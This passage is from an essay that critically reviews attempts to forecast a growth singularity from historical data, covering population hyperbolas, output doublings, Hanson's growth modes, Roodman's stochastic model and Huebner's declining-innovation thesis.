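If this is correct, forecasts based on population give roughly the same date whenever they are made, while forecasts based on milestone lists may well not.

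But the paper doesn't include the calculation, and Charlemagne had no figures for world population. Modern estimates for his period don't clearly support the claim. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's atlas of population history puts the world's population at 170 million in the year 1 and 220 million in 800. A simple hyperbola through these two points becomes infinite around the year 3500. The estimates for Napoleon's period support the claim much better. The atlas gives 545 million people in 1650 and 900 million in 1800, and the same method gives 2030.

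So the forecast date was fairly stable by 1800, but it was still wrong. A forecast that stays the same for 150 years can fail if people change their behavior in the last 50 years.

The date was also less certain than the published margin of 5.5 years suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, notes that an end date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. The published margin assumes that a hyperbola is the right kind of curve.

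### Doublings of world output

Many economists would rather measure output than population, since a country can get richer while its population shrinks. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, and the next seven took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975.

These doublings are also a list of milestones, but every step is the same size by definition, so the list doesn't need the assumption that all milestones are equally important. The intervals between doublings shrank by a factor of more than 60, which is much better evidence of past acceleration than a list of inventions.

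The doublings still don't give a stable end date. The three-date rule would have put the end of the series in 1980 if applied in 1960, and in 2020 if applied in 1975. For the series to continue, the next doubling had to take less than 15 years. It took 20, so in 1995 the rule gave no date, and the doubling after that took even longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged very far behind the long-run trend.

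The early figures are also much less reliable than the recent ones. The economist Bradford DeLong built the series from modern output data, historical population estimates and crude guesses at income per person, so for most of history the output figures are largely the population figures multiplied by a guess. If true output in the year 0 was double his estimate, the first doubling in the series did not happen.

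### Hanson's three growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the economy grows exponentially at a steady rate for a very long time, then moves fairly quickly to a much faster rate. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he fitted two million years of world product with three of these periods of steady growth, or modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry.

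Hanson has to rely mostly on population to measure growth under hunting. About 10,000 of our ancestors were alive two million years ago, and by ten thousand years ago there were about four million people, which is between eight and nine doublings. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he estimates that the modern economy doubles about every 15 years, roughly sixty times faster than under farming. He also thinks the move to industry is unfinished and that the doubling time is heading towards six years.

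| Mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 230,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 |
| Industry | about 15 years now, about 6 eventually | 60 now, 150 eventually |

Hanson forecasts that the next mode will grow faster than industry by a similar factor. If it grows 60 times faster than today's economy, output will double every three months. If it grows 250 times faster than an economy that doubles every six years, output will double every nine days. He expected this mode to appear within about a century, because each earlier mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one replaced it. A factor of 300 is about eight doublings, which would take 120 years at the present pace.

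This forecast has no singularity date, since growth within each mode is exponential. It is still more dramatic than most forecasts that give one. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says the change to an economy that doubles every month or faster would take less than five years.

But the forecast rests on only the two speed-ups between the three modes, which are too few to show how much such factors usually vary. If the next factor were 10, output would double every year and a half, which would be extraordinary but far slower than every nine days. The timing is just as uncertain, because only the hunting and farming modes have finished. The start of industry is also hard to date, since growth in parts of Europe was already picking up in the centuries before 1800.

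Hanson acknowledges this. He writes in his abstract that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, and in the passage quoted in *A note on historical economic growth* he makes the forecast conditional on the next transition resembling the earlier ones. He has also proposed a historical test. If he is right, foragers' capacities should have grown at a fairly smooth rate, with only temporary setbacks from disasters, but he admits that the data for that period are pretty poor.

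### Roodman's explosion in 2047

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out to fit the acceleration without assuming that it came in separate steps. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) explains the work for general readers. The full paper, Roodman (2026), gives a median date of 2047 for an explosion in world output.

Roodman's model has the same kind of feedback as von Foerster's, in which a larger economy can grow at a faster rate, but it adds random shocks at every moment. A plague or a run of good luck changes the size of the economy, which affects all later growth. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories rather than a single curve. In some of them output never explodes, meaning it never becomes infinite, and in the others it does so at different dates. Output has exploded by 2047 in half of the histories, and Roodman finds an explosion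 at some point almost inevitable.

Adding randomness improves on von Foerster's equation, which treats every departure from the curve as an error that has no effect on what happens next. The Black Death did have an effect, because it reduced the population from which later growth had to start.

Roodman reports that most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicts. If the model described the shocks correctly, only about a fifth of the figures should fall in that range, so the fit is a little too close. One likely reason is that the people who reconstructed ancient output smoothed over ups and downs they had no records of.

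In a reply to Roodman under *Modeling the human trajectory*, a commenter compares his model with an earlier one by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer found that for about a million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth. This pattern ended a couple of centuries ago, when people above a certain income stopped having more children as they got richer. The commenter argues that models of early growth normally stop fitting the data in this way, so it would be no surprise if Roodman's did too.

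AI is the main reason to think the old feedback could return. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas that raised output. Then families got smaller, and more output no longer led to more people. If machines could do research, a richer world could build more of them, and more output would again lead to more ideas. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another growth explosion. He also argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

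This is a serious argument, but it depends on what machines can do and how quickly people can build them, and twelve thousand years of output figures contain almost no information about either. The fit can show that explosive growth would be consistent with the distant past, but not that AI will cause it. The date of 2047 also comes from a feedback that has been weak for fifty years.

Hanson and Roodman also show how little the data restrict the choice of curve, since steps and smooth acceleration both fit. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, apparently Roodman, argues that if a researcher assumes only that output follows some curve plus an error, any curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline, because the error can absorb whatever the curve misses. He says a proper model has to specify how the errors arise, but adds that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics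 may be no more enlightening than verbal debate.

### Patents

Population and output measure the results of invention. Patent counts come closer to measuring invention, and they don't point to a singularity date. Bellina and colleagues, whose combinatorial model can produce several kinds of growth, found that the number of US patents rose very quickly until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since then. The number of distinct technology codes used to classify patents grew more slowly, rising by about the same number each year until 1980.

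The start date matters here as well. A forecaster in 1860 would have seen a new patent system growing much faster than it ever would again, and could easily have fitted a hyperbola to that growth. Patent counts are precise, but they also reflect the law and the habits of companies, and patents only partly overlap with important inventions.

### Huebner's declining rate of innovation

The physicist Jonathan Huebner drew a much gloomier conclusion from similar data. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the 1450s from a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He divided the number of events per year by the world's population and fitted a modified bell curve, which peaked in 1873.

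Huebner then did the same for patents granted to US residents, divided by the US population, and found a peak in 1916. He concluded that the world had reached about 85 per cent of the technology that would ever be economically feasible, and projected that it would reach 90 per cent by 2018 and 95 per cent by 2038. He thought the decline might instead come from a limit of the human brain, in which case AI could reverse it.

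Much of this result comes from dividing by population. Huebner's formula gives about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873, when the world had about 1.4 billion people, or some 23 events a year in total. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler 2005) gives a rate of about seven per billion around 2000, or just over 40 events a year among six billion people. The total therefore nearly doubled while the rate per person fell by more than half.

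Even the total is evidence against hyperbolic growth. Korotayev's curve for Modis's 28 milestones rises more than fivefold between 1873 and 2000. The list of thousands of events shows much less acceleration, although both lists come from people looking back from about the same time.

Huebner's patent data don't follow his bell curve very closely either. Reason (2005) reported that patents per head had fallen by half by 1985 but were back to 75 per cent of their peak by 1999, whereas a bell curve keeps falling after its peak. Huebner mentioned the upswing, but still thought a bell curve fitted better than an exponential.

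Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, objected to dividing by the world's population, arguing that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of it. If that share halves, innovation per head halves too, even if every innovator is as productive as before. Huebner had partly anticipated this by using US patents, since much of the world's population growth was in poor countries that contributed little to new technology. The American figures had a peak as well. In Adler's article, Modis agreed that growth in the rate of change couldn't last, but he expected a long, slow decline from a peak around 2005, in line with his own bell curve.

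Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list was arbitrary and had "no basis as a measure of innovation", a criticism that could also be made of the chart of fifteen lists of events Kurzweil was about to publish. The criticism is fair, because Bunch and Hellemans, for example, have 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner pointed this out himself and argued that removing minor improvements would make the decline steeper.

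The list has some outside support. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray's survey stops in 1950, so it can't confirm the decline in the half-century that matters most for the forecast.

John Smart, who runs a think tank on accelerating change, accepted Huebner's numbers but thought they missed innovations that people no longer see. Designing and building a modern car takes an enormous amount of computation, almost none of which appears in history books. Huebner replied that an innovation historians don't notice is probably a minor one. But this again requires someone to judge which events matter, which measurement was supposed to avoid.

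Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested measuring capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport, the capacity of data links and the cost of computing. Anyone can check these figures, and they don't depend on what historians find memorable. He added that some had grown exponentially and others hadn't, so a forecaster would still have to decide which represents technological change as a whole.
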